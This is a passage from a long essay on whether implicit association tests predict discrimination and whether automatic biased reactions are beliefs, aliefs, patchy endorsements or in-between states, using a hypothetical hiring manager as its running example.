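The 45 per cent refers to variance in the estimated tendency behind the four tasks, not in what people did in any single task. The tasks had weak internal reliability, meaning that people who favoured white partners in one did not consistently do so in the others. If, to use invented figures, the combined questionnaires had a reliability of 0.8 and the combined tasks 0.3, the questionnaires would explain only 45 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent, of the variance in the observed behaviour. The 45 per cent is therefore not comparable with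 the 1.4 per cent for self-report in the 2009 review, which came from ordinary correlations.

In *Willful Incompetence*, a post on the blog Replication Index, Schimmack quotes the study's uncorrected correlations between the race IAT and the four behavioural tasks as 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11. Even the highest explains only 2 per cent of the variance.

Unreliable outcome measures lower the raw correlations of any predictor, so the IAT's low correlations are not due only to the IAT itself. But if the four tasks have little in common, there is little evidence for the tendency that the model infers from them, so estimates about that tendency are uncertain.

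Self-report may also predict behaviour well partly because the studies were done in laboratories. A participant who wants to appear fair can deliberately report no preference on a questionnaire and then treat Black and white partners alike. The manager gives each file a minute or two and nobody counts her decisions, so her answers might predict her conduct less well. The collaborators agree that the next step is to study organisations, especially settings where people have to account for their decisions.

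They also found some evidence that indirect measures predict behaviour better for people with weaker executive function (the mental control that lets a person hold back a first response) or little motivation to control prejudice. This makes sense if people who can and want to override an automatic reaction often do so. The manager gets angry when colleagues break the rule of equal treatment, so she is presumably motivated to control prejudice. If the finding holds, her IAT score would predict her conduct less well than a more indifferent colleague's score would predict his.

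The collaborators write that their results can be read optimistically or pessimistically. An optimist can point out that the link between indirect measures and discrimination still appeared in a large sample, after corrections for measurement error, and with hostile critics involved. A pessimist can reply that 2.5 per cent is very little from four reaction-time and priming tasks when the questionnaires did so much better. Both accept the same numbers but disagree about how large an effect must be to matter.

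In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Participants rarely gave up their original theory, though many came away with a more refined view of the problem.

### One attitude or two?

Critics outside the collaboration doubt even the 2.5 per cent. In December 2025, Tommaso Feraco and Schimmack responded to the study's preprint, which they cite as Axt et al. (2025). It has the same title and number of participants as the published study, and an almost identical abstract. Both argue, as Schimmack had before, that the indirect measures and the questionnaires may measure the same racial attitude.

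Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of ratial attitudes*, uses a simulation to show how one attitude can look like two. He simulated 1,000 people whose behaviour depended only on one attitude, then gave each person two noisy scores for it, one labelled "explicit" and the other "implicit". When he used both scores to predict behaviour, each appeared to add something to the other, with effects of 0.19 and 0.10. Both scores measured the same attitude, but their errors differed, so together they gave a better estimate of it than either did alone.

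The simulation's result holds for raw scores, but Axt and colleagues used a model that corrects for measurement error. Axt, Buttrick and Feng recommend such models for this reason. They also describe an earlier study of 15,000 people and 250 outcomes, in which the corrected and uncorrected methods reached the same conclusion about the IAT 91 per cent of the time. So Feraco's artefact is real but may not be common.

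Feraco then reanalysed the collaboration's data, adding a general attitude behind both kinds of measure. The part specific to self-report still predicted discrimination strongly, at 0.60, while the part specific to indirect measures had an effect of 0.09, which chance could explain. However, the model he prints estimates eight unknown quantities from only six variances and covariances of its three factors (implicit, explicit and discrimination). Unless he imposed some further constraint, many other values would fit the data equally well, including values that give the indirect measures a larger role.

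Schimmack's objection is harder to answer. In *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, also on Replication Index, he examines how strongly the four indirect measures load on a common factor, the supposed implicit attitude. Evaluative priming loads at about 0.08, so that factor explains less than 1 per cent of its variance. The affect misattribution procedure loads at 0.25, so the factor explains about 6 per cent. The other two measures are versions of the IAT, so the "implicit attitude" is mostly whatever they have in common.

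That could be an attitude, but it could also be a way of doing IATs. Schimmack compares the two tests to thermometers lying in direct sunlight, which agree closely because the sun is heating both. The published model assumes that the two IATs share only the attitude. If both scores also depend on, say, a participant's skill at sorting, the model will include that effect in the implicit attitude and so overestimate how distinct the implicit attitude is from the explicit one.

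The behavioural data give Schimmack some support. If the IAT measured the underlying attitude better than the other indirect tasks do, it should also predict behaviour better. But the affect misattribution procedure correlated with the four behavioural tasks at 0.06, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.12, slightly higher than the IAT on three of them, despite its much lower loading. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption behind the world's most widely used implicit bias test*, also reports an analysis of about 109,000 sessions on 39 topics, which suggested that IAT scores reflect people's efforts to avoid mistakes more than their automatic associations. A person's cautiousness would affect both IATs, so it is a plausible candidate for the shared influence Schimmack proposes.

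In the published model, which makes this assumption, the implicit and explicit attitudes correlate at 0.41. When Schimmack instead assumed that the IAT and the affect misattribution procedure were equally valid, the correlation rose to about 0.74 (95 per cent interval 0.56 to 0.92). He also fitted a model with only one attitude behind all twelve measures. It fitted poorly at first, but very well once he allowed for extra overlap between the two IATs, between two of the questionnaires and between two of the behavioural tasks. That model has no separate implicit attitude that could add anything to self-report.

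Models with two attitudes also fit well, so a good fit does not prove that there is only one. The interval around 0.74 also excludes 1, which suggests that the two kinds of measure are not quite interchangeable. But Schimmack shows that the case for a distinct implicit attitude depends heavily on an untested assumption about two very similar tasks. Running many versions of an analysis does not test an assumption that they all share. The comments under *Willful Incompetence* include replies in the names of Nosek, Greenwald and Banaji, but these are labelled as written by AI, so they are not evidence of how the test's defenders would respond.

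If Schimmack is right, a hidden second attitude cannot explain the manager's unequal shortlists. She may be less candid on questionnaires than she seems, or the cause may be something that neither a questionnaire nor an IAT measures, such as hobbies she shares with some candidates.

### Does changing the score change behaviour?

A correlation between test scores and discrimination would not show that automatic associations cause discrimination. One way to test whether they do is to change people's scores and see whether their behaviour changes too.

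Scores on implicit measures can change. In *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (2014), Lai and colleagues compared 17 brief interventions. Eight reduced white participants' implicit preference for white people, but none consistently reduced explicit preferences. The most effective involved participants personally, or linked Black people with good things and white people with bad ones, for example by having participants imagine a Black rescuer and a white attacker. Nine interventions failed to reduce implicit preferences, including asking people to consider egalitarian values. This suggests that the manager could sincerely rehearse her commitment to equality without changing her score.

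Two years later, in *Reducing implicit racial preferences II*, Lai and a larger team tested whether such changes last. In two studies with 6,321 participants, all nine interventions lowered scores immediately, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later. If the manager took one of these exercises on Monday, her associations would probably return to normal before she finished the week's applications.

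In *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, Forscher and colleagues (2019) tested whether changing people's scores on implicit measures also changes their behaviour. They combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants in a network meta-analysis, which can compare two procedures that were never tested against each other if both were tested against a common alternative. Most procedures had weak effects on the scores, under 0.3 standard deviations, and their effects on behaviour were generally trivial. The researchers also tested whether the procedures changed behaviour by changing the scores, and found no evidence that they did.

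This counts against the simple view that the IAT measures a cause of discrimination and that lowering the score removes the cause. It doesn't refute every version of that view, because most of the studies used a single short session, which might change how someone handles the sorting task for an hour while leaving a lifelong association intact. Noisy measures of behaviour also make mediation hard to detect. But an employer who wants fairer shortlists has little reason to buy a training course just because it lowers IAT scores. If a manager's D score fell from 0.45 to 0.20 after a course, the employer would still have to check whether her next shortlists were fairer.

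### A test score and a record of conduct

Suppose the employer has only the manager's D score. If scores and conduct correlate at 0.10, as in the largest meta-analysis, and both follow a bell curve, then 53 per cent of people with above-average scores will also discriminate more than average, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With the 2009 figure of 0.274, the proportion rises to only 59 per cent. Both percentages are for a single sitting of the test, so they already reflect how its imprecision limits prediction.

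Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek made a good case in 2015 that even effects as small as the lower estimates could have large consequences for society, because a small bias can affect many people at once or the same person many times. Over a thousand applications, for example, group B loses eighty places to the manager's own preference, which chance could hide in any one batch of files.

A test can also be more useful when decisions are repeated, because a long run of decisions is less noisy than a single one. The four raw correlations in the 2026 study average about 0.08. If, for illustration, people's behaviour in any two such tasks correlated at 0.15, the IAT's correlation with their average behaviour over very many tasks would approach 0.08/√0.15, or about 0.21. That would be an improvement, but it would still leave more than 95 per cent of the variance unexplained. The estimate also assumes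 that the bias behind the score affects decisions in the same direction each time, which is uncertain because scores and behaviour are only weakly linked.

An employer with a thousand decisions per group can compare the shortlisting rates directly. The manager's rates, 30 and 22 per cent, differ by 8 percentage points with a standard error of about 2, so a 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 4 to 12 points. If she had treated the groups alike, chance would have produced a gap this large about once in 20,000 times. Her D score of 0.45, by contrast, was compatible with no lasting preference.

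This evidence would stand even if every criticism of the IAT were correct. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, who harshly criticises indirect measures in *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*, relays a similar point from Gawronski that people can probably still act in biased ways without being aware of it, even if the tests fail to measure this. Inzlicht says psychologists focused on performance on a computer task and neglected the harder work of studying unconscious bias in the real world. Similarly, finding out how often the user orders ice cream doesn't require a reaction-time test.

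A record of decisions also has weaknesses. The manager's shortlists are evidence of unequal treatment only because the two groups were equally qualified, and in a real company someone would have to establish that they were. A pattern from one job may not carry over to another with different applicants or more time per file. And a count of decisions doesn't show whether, as she rejects a file, she believes what she says about the two groups.

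## Are automatic reactions beliefs or something else?

Whether the manager believes what she says while she rejects a file depends on what her reaction to the file is. If it is only a habit, it does not conflict with her belief. If it is an unconscious belief that members of group B are less able, she holds two beliefs that cannot both be true. Philosophers have defended both views and several in between.

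### Gendler's alief

In 2007 a glass walkway opened 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. Nobody who seriously doubted its steel supports would step onto it, yet a reporter saw one visitor clinging to the side with one hand and to a security guard's arm with the other. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler argues that such visitors wholeheartedly believe the walkway is safe. They would say so if asked and would bet on it. They also have what she calls an alief, which registers the long drop and amounts roughly to "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

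A typical alief has three linked parts. On the walkway these are a representation (the look of a cliff edge), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to act (the muscles prepare to step back). Something in the surroundings or in the person's own thoughts sets off all three together, whether or not she notices. In a companion paper, *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (2008), Gendler describes an alief more briefly as an innate or habitual propensity to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way. The stimulus is "apparent" because the visitor is responding to how the drop looks.

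Gendler considers whether visitors who feel afraid on a glass bridge might simply have a small doubt about the glass. She compares them with a man, described by the philosopher H. H. Price, who avoids walking under ladders but goes under one without a qualm when he is about to miss a train. Fear on a glass bridge does not go away in an emergency. Gendler says that if her child were in danger on the far side, she would cross, completely certain that the glass would hold, and would still shudder.

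Aliefs can also be mundane. Gendler once left her wallet at home, flew to another city and borrowed cash from a friend. While explaining to him that she needed the money because she didn't have her wallet, she was searching her bag for the wallet to put the cash in.

Gendler separates alief from belief mainly because they change in different ways. In a passage quoted in *Beliefs and biases* (Spaulding, 2021), she says that beliefs change when the evidence changes, whereas aliefs change when habits do. An engineer's report might persuade a nervous visitor that the walkway is safe, but only repeated crossings would stop her trembling.

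Gendler also uses an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. The experimenter poured sugar from a commercial box into two empty bottles while the participant watched. The participant then chose which bottle to label "sucrose, table sugar" and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". People were reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened from the "not poison" bottle, although the label was true and they had put it there themselves. They did not believe the bottle held cyanide, and nobody had asked them to imagine that it did. Gendler concludes that the mention of poison was enough to set off the reaction and that the "not" made little difference.

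Gendler (2011) applies the idea to race in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*. Someone may believe without qualification that all races are equal and still have associations that conflict with that belief. On this view, a name on a file might give the manager a faint sense of a poor fit, a slight coolness and a readiness to move on to the next applicant, while her belief that the groups are equally able remains intact.

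Gendler thinks that knowing a stereotype is enough to produce such associations. She cites research in which prejudiced and unprejudiced Americans knew the stereotype of Black people equally well and differed only in whether they endorsed it. Like the cultural explanation of IAT scores, this might explain why managers in general lean towards group A, but not why this manager leans further than her colleague.

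Calling the reaction an alief does not excuse it. Gendler points out that something is wrong if you believe one thing and alieve the opposite, whereas you break no rule by merely imagining the opposite. The manager's reactions ought to fit her beliefs, and she has reason to change them when they don't.

The man who keeps ordering ice cream fits the theory less well. The hour, the sofa and the app may well set off a routine, much as a handful of cash set Gendler looking for her wallet. But his reaction need not represent anything false, because he knows what ice cream does to his sleep and at eleven o'clock he wants it anyway. Gendler mentions that there might be a state, "cesire", related to desire as alief is to belief, but she takes no position on what it would be like.

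### Do beliefs follow evidence better than reactions do?

Schwitzgebel objects that habitual reactions often respond to evidence and that avowals often do not. Nagel's *Gendler on alief* (2011) discusses experiments that support both claims.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, people try to make money by drawing cards from four decks. Two decks pay well at first but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay less but come out ahead. After the first twenty cards, and every ten cards after that, the experimenter asks players what they know and feel about the game. Antoine Bechara and his colleagues found that players began to sweat slightly before drawing from the bad decks, and began to avoid them, before reporting any suspicion. The average player had a hunch by about the fiftieth card, and most could explain it by about the eightieth. Their automatic reactions had apparently registered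 the evidence first. Other researchers later argued that the questions were too crude and that players knew more early on than they had reported, but accepted that players could choose well without consciously consulting this knowledge.

Avowals can also shift without any evidence. In a 1959 experiment, participants spent an hour on tedious tasks, and the experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it had been fun. Those paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did, apparently because $1 was too little to justify the lie, so they brought their opinion into line with what they had said. When Gawronski and Strack added an implicit measure to this kind of procedure in 2004, a small payment changed the attitudes people reported but not their implicit attitudes.

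Nagel suggests that mild social rewards might work the same way outside the laboratory. A manager whose colleagues approve when she praises equality could gradually come to mean it without learning anything new about applicants. Her avowal would be sincere but not based on evidence.

Ordinary beliefs can also resist evidence. In *Against Alief*, discussed below, Eric Mandelbaum cites members of a doomsday cult whose faith grew stronger after the predicted date passed. Spaulding's examples include her belief that her children are the cleverest and cutest around. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, which argues for defining belief by its role in action, also objects that ordinary mental states respond to evidence only imperfectly.

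Gendler can reply that her claim is partly about what belief ought to do. A cult member who ignores a failed prophecy is believing badly, but a visitor who trembles on the glass is not misjudging the evidence, because her trembling was never a judgement. That reply seems right, and it preserves a difference between belief and alief. But it also means that we can't tell which one someone has just because it resists argument. If argument fails to change the manager's reaction, she might have an alief or a dogmatic belief.

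### Is an alief one state or three?

Nagel also questions whether the three parts form a single state. On the walkway, the sight of the drop seems to cause anxiety, which then causes hesitation. If so, a good explanation would describe how the parts interact, and calling the whole sequence an "alief" might add little. Mandelbaum similarly objects that, in all of Gendler's examples, one of the parts explains each reaction. He says the feeling explains the fear, and the readiness to act explains the step back.

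Gendler anticipated this worry, replying that needing three words to describe a state does not show that it is made of three states. An infant's response to its mother, for example, may be a single bundle of recognition, comfort and sucking, from which separate beliefs and desires develop only later.

That may be true of infants, but research on phobias suggests that adults can have an automatic association without acting on it. On several implicit measures, people with a phobia of spiders did not differ significantly from people without one. The researchers concluded that most people have the negative association, and that people with the phobia cannot or do not override it. If Gendler replied that everyone alieves that spiders are dangerous and only some people act on it, the alief would no longer explain why one person flees and another removes the spider. Similarly, two managers might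 have the same automatic coolness towards group B, but only one might let it affect her shortlist.

Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that many of Gendler's cases require no new kind of state because ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain them. Nagel sketches one possible explanation of this kind, in which the desire for self-preservation is so strong and inflexible that a merely apparent cliff triggers it. This is plausible for heights and disgust, but less so for the wallet, because Gendler had no overpowering desire to put money into an object she knew was hundreds of miles away.

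### Mandelbaum's case for unconscious beliefs

In *Against Alief*, Eric Mandelbaum presents Gendler with a dilemma about what an alief contains. A thought with propositional content, such as "This bottle contains poison", is structured like a sentence, so it can be true or false and can serve as a premise. A mere association has no such structure, so if "salt" makes you think of "pepper", you have not claimed anything about either.

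If aliefs can have propositional content, as Gendler allows, Mandelbaum cannot see how they differ from beliefs. Someone who believes that there is a tiger in her bed will also feel fear and get ready to run, and this belief, like an alief, can be unconscious and triggered by her surroundings. If aliefs instead contain only associations, he argues, they cannot explain the behaviour that Gendler introduced them to explain.

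One of Mandelbaum's arguments for this second point is that people in Rozin's experiments were wary of one particular bottle. If the label had merely brought "cyanide", "danger" and "avoid" to mind in turn, they should have been just as wary of the window or the experimenter's forehead. He concludes that they must have been thinking something like "that is dangerous cyanide".

This argument is not decisive, because a reaction can have a precise target without having the structure of a sentence. A rat that falls ill after tasting a new flavour will later avoid that flavour but not everything else in its cage. Most psychologists would explain this by conditioning, since learned associations can attach to whatever the animal is currently perceiving.

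Mandelbaum's argument from inference is stronger. Newman and colleagues found that people would pay extra for clothing that a celebrity they admired had worn, but a much smaller premium if it had since been washed. Most people have pleasant associations with clean laundry, so if only associations were involved, washing should, if anything, raise the price. Mandelbaum proposes that people unconsciously think something of the celebrity is in the cloth, and infer that washing removes it. This thought acts as a premise, so it cannot be a mere association.

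But a collector may openly prefer an unwashed stage shirt for the same reason he prefers an unrestored painting, without any hidden belief about essences. Even if Mandelbaum is right about the shirt, reactions to ethnic groups may not work the same way.

Some evidence about groups does support his view. In his blog post *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, the philosopher Neil Levy describes experiments in which participants who had negative implicit attitudes towards one group learned that its members disliked a second, unfamiliar group. The participants then developed positive implicit attitudes towards the second group. A simple association should have made the second group look bad, because participants had learned about it alongside a disliked group and the idea of dislike. They seem instead to have reasoned that their enemy's enemy was a friend. A commenter on the post noted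 that Greenwald and colleagues had offered an associative explanation of such effects in 2002, but Levy doubted that it could explain a complete reversal.

Mandelbaum suspects that ordinary beliefs produce the automatic reactions in all these cases, although these beliefs are unconscious and people did not acquire them by reasoning. He says that some cases of implicit racism might involve such a belief. He accepts that his view implies that people hold contradictory beliefs, a conclusion Gendler introduced the concept of alief to avoid.

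### Patchy endorsements and traits

Levy accepts that implicit attitudes are more than associations, but he denies that they are beliefs. A person can use a belief in many different inferences, combine it with her other beliefs, notice what it rules out and give it up when it proves false. According to Levy, implicit attitudes can be used in only some of these ways. His evidence includes people's reactions to the "not poison" label, which should have reassured them if they had been drawing inferences from its meaning. Implicit attitudes also fail to update when they should, and sometimes update in ways that make no logical sense.

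Levy calls these states "patchy endorsements". By "endorsement" he means only that the state represents something as being so, not that the person approves of it on reflection. He thinks they usually influence behaviour by tipping decisions that people make for other reasons. In the hiring studies he mentions, participants chose a man over a woman and cited his qualifications. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, participants still chose the man, now citing the qualifications that had not been enough for the woman. Similarly, the manager may have a real reason for every rejection, while her implicit attitude affects how good an applicant from group B has to be.

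According to Spaulding, Edouard Machery thinks an attitude is a character trait, like patience. He rejects the assumption, shared by the other three, that an implicit attitude is a particular mental state. A patient person tends to wait calmly, listen to the end and forgive delays, and many different mental states may contribute to those tendencies. Machery's evidence is that indirect measures correlate only weakly with each other and that people's scores change from one occasion to the next. If all the measures measured one mental state, he argues, their results should agree much better.

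Noise in the tests weakens this argument, because it makes even a perfectly stable mental state look unstable. After allowing for the unreliability of both tests, scores on the IAT and evaluative priming correlate fairly well for race but hardly at all for self-esteem. Machery's view may therefore be right about some attitudes and wrong about others.

### What would change the manager's reaction?

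The four views suggest different expectations about how to change a reaction, although their defenders have not always spelled these out.

| If the reaction is | A good argument should | Retraining should |
|---|---|---|
| an alief | change her belief but mostly leave the reaction alone | change the reaction gradually, as practice changes a habit |
| an unconscious belief | change the reaction if it addresses what she unconsciously believes, unless she holds the belief dogmatically | change the reaction if the new experience counts as evidence |
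| a patchy endorsement | succeed with some inferences and fail with others, such as those that depend on "not" | often succeed, sometimes in ways that the evidence does not justify |
| part of a trait | change whichever of the underlying states it reaches | change some of her reactions and not others |

One set of experiments looks like good evidence for alief. As Nagel describes them, Olson and Fazio (2006) showed white Americans a long stream of pictures and words, supposedly for a study of attention. The stream included pairings of Black people with positive words and images, and of white people with negative ones, hidden among many irrelevant items. Participants did not notice the pattern and did no better than chance when asked which pairings they had seen. In a second experiment, people who had seen such pairings no longer showed the usual bias on an evaluative priming task, but their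 answers to questionnaires about race were the same as everyone else's. In a third, the effect on the priming task was still there two days later.

Experience had changed the participants' reactions without changing their stated views, as Gendler would expect. But Mandelbaum could explain this too. Someone who repeatedly sees Black people alongside good things has received evidence of a sort, and an unconscious belief might change in response. Nagel concludes that both kinds of attitude are arguably shaped by evidence, though by different types. The experiment shows that reactions and avowals can change separately, which is a problem for anyone who thinks they express a single state, but it does not show that the reactions are associations.

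Failed interventions are just as hard to interpret, because their failure fits both the view that automatic reactions are beliefs and the view that they are habits. Spaulding reports that critics of the belief view cite the finding by Lai and colleagues that brief exercises change implicit attitudes for a few hours or days at most. But many of those exercises gave people no evidence. Imagining a heroic Black rescuer, for example, is no reason to think better of real Black people, so it should not change a belief for long. It should not change a habit for long either. Gendler follows Aristotle, who held that people become just by doing just acts, and five minutes of practice is unlikely to be enough.

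An argument can also fail because it addresses the wrong content. Spaulding recommends finding out exactly what a bias represents before asking whether it responds to evidence. Suppose the manager's reaction represents members of group B as likely to leave within a year. Statistics about their ability would not affect it, but it might still respond to evidence about how long they stay.

A better test would show two groups of participants identical pairings but tell one group that every pairing was false. The groups should react differently if their reactions are beliefs and alike if they are associations. Spaulding cites a similar 2008 study by Gawronski and colleagues, in which people formed equivalent implicit attitudes from a piece of information and from its negation. That result counts against the belief view, while the experiments on enemies' enemies count against simple association.

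Levy's account fits both results, which makes it the best description of the evidence so far, but it fits them partly because it predicts very little. Unless Levy can say in advance which inferences a patchy endorsement will enter into, almost any new result would be compatible with his account.

Forscher and colleagues found that changing people's scores on implicit measures did not reliably change their behaviour, which gives some support to Machery's view. If a test score reflects only one part of a trait, changing that part may leave the others in place. But noisy measures of behaviour could produce the same result.

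The experiments do support some practical advice for the manager. If the word "not" has no effect on her reactions, a memo saying that group B is not less able might reinforce her association of the group with lower ability. Levy mentions evidence that taking classes taught mostly by women has a lasting effect on implicit attitudes, though star professors don't seem to help, because people treat them as exceptions. The manager might likewise benefit more from working for years with ordinary colleagues from group B than from seeing a poster of a famous member of the group. Levy also recommends keeping the trigger out of sight, as orchestras do when they audition players behind a screen. The manager could have someone remove names and other signs of ethnic group from the files. If those details trigger her reaction, this should help whichever theory is true.

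### What happens to her avowal?

If Gendler is right, the manager does believe, as she says, that the groups are equally able. Her shortlists show that she has an automatic reaction she needs to correct, but they give no reason to doubt that she holds this belief.

On Mandelbaum's view, someone who says that two groups are equally able may be reporting a real belief while also holding another belief that contradicts it. Her statement "I believe that the groups are equally able" would then be true, but "I don't believe that group B is less able" would be false, even though she would say both with equal sincerity. In *The Limits of the Doxastic*, Crane and Farkas (2022) distinguish a belief, which governs what someone does, from the conscious episode of acknowledging it. On that distinction, her avowal could reveal one of her beliefs without revealing all of them.

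Her shortlists alone would not establish this contradiction, because she might unconsciously believe that applicants from group B would soon leave, which could be true even if they are equally able.

Levy would say that her only belief on the matter is the egalitarian one, but that she also has a state that represents group B as in some way worse and sometimes functions like a belief. Her avowal would therefore be accurate about her beliefs but leave out part of how she sees the applicants.

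If Machery is right, her attitude towards group B is a mixed trait that shows in what she says about the group, in her shortlists, and in any warmth or coolness she feels when she meets its members. It would then be a mistake to look for a state that her avowal reports correctly or incorrectly. Schwitzgebel takes a related approach to belief, on which there may be no plain yes or no answer to whether she believes in equality.

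The dispute matters less for what she values than for what she believes. Even an unconscious belief that group B is less able would not contradict the principle that equal records deserve equal treatment, though it would make the principle harder to follow, because she would keep seeing equal records as unequal. Her commitment to the principle depends more on what she does when someone shows her the tally, and none of the four theories predicts that.

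## Can a person neither believe nor disbelieve in equality?

Gendler, Mandelbaum and Levy disagree about why the manager is cool towards applicants from group B, but each could say that she believes the two groups are equally able. Schwitzgebel thinks that for some people it is neither quite right nor quite wrong to say this. He calls their condition in-between belief, and he argues for it from his account of what a belief is.

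### Belief as a pattern of tendencies

Schwitzgebel's blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) uses the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this tends to go to the fridge when he wants a beer, would feel surprised to find none there, and would conclude that he needn't stop at the shop. On this account, having the belief is just having enough of these tendencies, which philosophers call dispositions. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) included dispositions to feel and infer as well as to behave, so the account is not only about outward behaviour.

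A judgement is an event, whereas a disposition lasts even when nothing is triggering it, as salt stays soluble in the packet. You might judge over breakfast that New York may not exist in 200 years and then start thinking about your bus. You still believe it after the judging is over. Schwitzgebel notes that English reflects this difference, since we can say that someone "is guessing" that New York will vanish but not that he "is believing" it.

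Usually, when you judge that something is true, you become disposed to act accordingly. If you hear that John has replaced Georgia as head of department, you know at once whose office to visit. But sometimes the judgement doesn't change your dispositions. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his route to work will be closed for a month. The next morning he drives towards it anyway, remembering the email only when he sees the bridge, and he makes the same mistake the morning after.

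Someone can therefore have some of the dispositions that make up a belief and lack others. A computer can be stable in a similarly partial way. Suppose it almost never crashes except after printing. You could tell a child who wants to play games on it that it is stable, and tell a friend who needs to print a dissertation that it isn't. To describe it in general, you would have to explain when it crashes.

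### Juliet's dispositions

Juliet is a white professor who argues for racial equality. She has read the research on race and intelligence critically and finds the case for equality compelling. But on the first day of term, the Black students never look bright to her. She may know this about herself and want to change.

| | Fits a belief in equal intelligence | Conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging | affirms equality whenever she considers the question | thinks some students look brighter than others, and never the Black ones |
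| Feeling | is shocked by openly racist opinions | is more surprised by a good essay from a Black student |
| Inferring | accepts the arguments for equality | needs more evidence to conclude that a Black job applicant is clever |
| Acting | argues for equality, and sometimes makes an effort to read Black students' comments generously | grades and leads discussions in a biased way, and can be patronising when she tries not to |

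Both columns include thoughts as well as reflexes. Her shock at a racist remark is as spontaneous as her surprise at a good essay, and on a hiring committee she could compare the applicants carefully and still underrate the Black ones.

### Five answers about Juliet

Schwitzgebel compares five answers, including his own, to the question of whether Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent. None of the other philosophers he discusses wrote about Juliet, so he applies what they said about similar cases to her.

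Aaron Zimmerman and Gendler would say that she does believe it, because belief is the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Zimmerman gives the example of a man who absent-mindedly takes his rubbish to where the bin used to be. It would be silly to call him ignorant or to give him evidence that the bin has moved, but we would do both if he really believed it was still there.

Schwitzgebel replies that our responses to Juliet are mixed. We can praise her for how she has weighed the research, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions. We can criticise her for assuming a student is slow, and a well-timed argument might even interrupt that assumption. He also doubts that Juliet's avowal depends only on evidence, since he suspects many liberals would be slow to change their minds if good evidence against equality appeared.

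He does agree with Gendler that the trembling visitor on the glass walkway believes it is safe. The trembling is a narrow exception to a pattern that otherwise fits that belief. Juliet's exceptions are much harder to set aside because they affect how she judges students, job applicants and cashiers.

David Hunter takes the opposite view, that Juliet believes Black people are less intelligent but is alienated from that belief, much as Frankfurt's smoker is alienated from his desire for a cigarette. This fits how she treats people most of the time, and Schwitzgebel admits that if he had to choose between the two beliefs, he would attribute the racist one to her. But Hunter's answer leaves out the side she would take in an argument and her best assessment of the evidence. Someone who rejects a claim as false and unjustified lacks one of the main dispositions of a person who believes it, so Schwitzgebel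 thinks an alienated belief is always an in-between one.

According to Darrell Rowbottom, people like Juliet may shift from one belief to the other as their circumstances change. She would believe in equality during a debate and lose confidence in it when she looked round her classroom. This account fits Ben, who seems to know about the bridge when he reads the email and to lose track of it while driving. It fits Juliet less well when she is mowing her lawn and thinking about neither race nor students, since she presumably still has some attitude then. She might also agree with every word of a Black student's essay defending racial equality while giving it too low a mark, in which case her avowed view and her bias would be active at once.

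Brie Gertler seems to think Juliet holds both beliefs, which would follow if sincere avowal and a general pattern of spontaneous reactions are each enough for belief. Fred Sommers may hold a similar view. He distinguishes accepting a proposition as true from taking the world to be a certain way, as an animal without language might. Schwitzgebel finds it confusing to say without qualification that Juliet believes both, just as it would be confusing to call the computer both reliable and unreliable. He thinks that adding that she is egalitarian in some respects and not in others already gives the in-between answer. He also thinks Sommers's division is too neat, because Juliet not only assents to equality but is also upset by racist displays.

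Schwitzgebel's answer is that Juliet is somewhere between believing in equality and not believing in it, and that a careful description should list her dispositions. This fits the table better than the other four answers do, partly because it commits him to so little. But someone with a biased record isn't necessarily in between. We know what the manager says about equality and how she shortlists, but not whether she is surprised when someone from group B does well, or whose advice she seeks at work. If her bias appears only when she has two minutes for a file, she may be closer to the visitor on the walkway than to Juliet.

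### When a plain answer is enough

Schwitzgebel still allows a plain "yes" when we are predicting what Juliet will say in a debate, and a plain "no" when we are advising a Black student about her class. Each answer leaves out only the half of the table that the listener doesn't need. We do the same when we call a five-foot-eleven man tall in one conversation but not in another.

Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, explains this by distinguishing two uses of belief ascriptions. Sometimes we ascribe a belief to report what a person would say for herself, and sometimes to predict or explain what she does. If I tell you that a colleague believes the class starts at two, you can expect her both to say so and to turn up at two. Most ascriptions serve both uses, so we rarely notice the difference. But what Juliet says doesn't match what she does, so saying that she "believes"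 something can't serve both uses.

Whether to answer "yes" or "no" therefore depends on the listener's purpose, but also on the facts. If Juliet graded Black students fairly and felt only brief surprise at their good essays, it would be wrong to warn a student against taking her class.

### Thinking too well of oneself

In the same paper, Schwitzgebel also gives a pragmatic argument against equating belief with avowal. He thinks the facts about people like Juliet are compatible with more than one use of the word "belief". Similarly, two people could agree on everything a woman feels and does but disagree about whether she counts as happy. He argues that when the facts leave us a choice, we should choose the usage that draws attention to what matters most.

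His example is Daniel, a graduate student who insists that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as professors. Daniel tips generously and argues the point with his right-leaning uncle. But he defers to doctors and engineers without thinking, and he sounds condescending when he tells a man clearing tables in a diner that the job is just as valuable as writing philosophy.

If believing something only required sincerely endorsing it, Daniel could ask himself whether he believes in equal respect and be pleased to find that he does. If belief also depends on how he lives, he has to notice how he behaves, such as whom he steps aside for in the hallway. Schwitzgebel, who says he sees a lot of himself in Daniel, fears that the easier test encourages a "noxiously comfortable" view of ourselves.

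Gendler could reply that we should keep the word "belief" for what people endorse and urge them to watch their aliefs as well. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to that in principle, but he guesses that philosophers will pay more attention to conduct if their central term, "belief", already covers it.

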